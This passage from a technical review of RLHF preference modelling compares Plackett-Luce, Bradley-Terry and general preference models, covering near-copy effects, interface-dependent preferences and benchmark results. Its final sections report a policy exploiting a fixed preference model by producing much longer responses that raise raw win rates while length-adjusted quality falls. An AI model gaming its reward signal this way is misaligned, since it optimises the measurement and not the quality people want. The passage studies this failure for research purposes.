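Plackett-Luce mishandles near-copies because it assumes what economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that preferences over text can't satisfy this assumption, since any message has others that mean virtually the same. Language models violate it too: *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) found that adding or removing irrelevant options significantly changed their rankings, and in the portfolio experiments independence was the axiom they satisfied least well.

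Bakshi and colleagues measured the effect for near-copies. Eight models answered 200 Arena prompts, and four other models picked the best of two or three answers, for 138,400 judgements in total. Some lists held one model's answer, a rival's answer and an answer from a close relative of the first model. In the comparison lists, an unrelated model of similar strength replaced the relative. Under Plackett-Luce, the odds of the rival against the first answer would be the same on both lists. With the relative present, the rival's log-odds were 0.10 higher (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). In the textbook case of perfect copies of equal quality, the shift would be log 2, or 0.69, about seven times as large.

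The shift is smaller still when responses are compared only within the same prompt, as they are for a reward model. It averaged 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09, although two of the four judges had a clear shift of 0.12. At η = 5, an error of 0.03 multiplies the odds between two responses by 1.2, and an error of 0.12 multiplies them by 1.8. Perfect copies would multiply them by 32.

There is less evidence from human raters. In PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen, ratings of two versions of a model were more correlated than ratings of unrelated models (0.50 against 0.14). But a model clearly lost votes to a near-copy in only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1. The models in these studies are less alike than several samples from one policy, so the effect could be larger on the lists an online learner would show. Learners that ask only for pairwise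 comparisons avoid the problem.

The form of the question also affects which response is preferred. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected ratings of single responses and rankings of the same responses, and found that the two disagreed in about 60% of cases, for both people and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Ties probably explain a good part of this, since people treated 30.9% of pairs as equal when ranking and 40.8% when rating. Still, the theorems assume that P(a beats b) is a fixed number for each pair. If it depends on the labelling interface, changing the interface during training changes the target.

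### General preference models on benchmarks

In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known comparison of the two kinds of model. Their general preference model is closely related to the bilinear model, and its network learns a short vector for each response. They trained it and a Bradley-Terry reward model on the same set of about 80,000 pairs, starting from the same networks. The table gives their best result on RewardBench and the outcome of training a policy for three rounds against each 8-billion-weight model.

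| Measure | Bradley-Terry | General preference model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 74.85% | 82.29% |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.56% | 91.90% |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate of the policy | 38.56% | 41.54% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 40.37% | 38.98% |
| Average length of the policy's responses | 1,969 | 3,249 |

The RewardBench gains can't come from representing cycles, because the benchmark consists of separate pairs of one better and one worse response, and some reward function ranks every pair correctly. The gains must come from how the two models learn and generalise, and partly from selection, because the table reports the best of four vector sizes as scored on RewardBench itself. With the smallest vector, the gains were 5.5 and 0.8 points. On the larger network, the general preference model did better on chat and slightly worse on reasoning at every vector size.

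Zhang and colleagues also tested cycles directly, using four sets of cyclic preferences they built from UltraFeedback by applying a different criterion to each pair, such as honesty to one and helpfulness to another. The general preference model predicted 100% of the labels in every set, while the Bradley-Terry model predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. No reward can get more than two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so the scores near 62% are close to the ceiling of 66.7%, although Zhang and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry results as close to random guessing. The test shows that the general preference model can learn cycles when they exist, but not how often people's preferences form them.

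A reward model can outperform Bradley-Terry for reasons other than cyclic preferences. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), reward models trained by regression on ratings outperformed Bradley-Terry models by a large margin on HelpSteer2, which has both ratings and preferences. Like a Bradley-Terry model, a regression model gives each response one number, so it can't represent a cycle. But it does learn from responses that annotators found indistinguishable, which the preference version of the dataset leaves out.

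### Linear heads and moving policies

The theory's assumption of a linear reward partly matches practice. As the RLHF Book describes, a reward model often ends in a small linear head, so its score is exactly a weighted sum of its current features. People's true reward may still not be linear in those features.

Zhang and colleagues' results give an indirect clue about how much the linear head misses. Replacing it with a richer one added 7.4 points on the 2-billion-weight network but only 1.3 on the 8-billion-weight one. We would expect this if a weighted sum of a larger network's features were nearly enough. But the two networks come from different families, and the comparison doesn't separate the head's effect from that of the layers below.

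The same experiments show more clearly what happens when the policy changes but the preference model stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues fitted the preference models in advance and then trained the policy in rounds. With their own training method and the 8-billion-parameter models, performance peaked in the second round under both preference models. Between the second and third rounds, the average response length under the general preference model grew from 2,115 to 3,249, while the length-adjusted win rate fell from 40.81% to 38.98%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, length barely changed and the win rate fell from 41.79% to 40.37%. With an earlier training method, performance under both preference models kept improving through the third round, though responses again grew longer under the general model.

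The policy had probably found a kind of response that the preference model overrated, which in one case was very long answers. In all 12 combinations of network size, training method and round, the general preference model led to a higher raw win rate than Bradley-Terry, but after adjusting for length, its win rate was lower in 10 of them. The model that scored higher on the benchmark was therefore often a less reliable guide once training had pushed the policy towards responses it misjudged. RewardBench measures accuracy on responses that other models wrote, while a regret bound requires the estimate to be accurate on the responses that the learner's own policy becomes more likely to produce.
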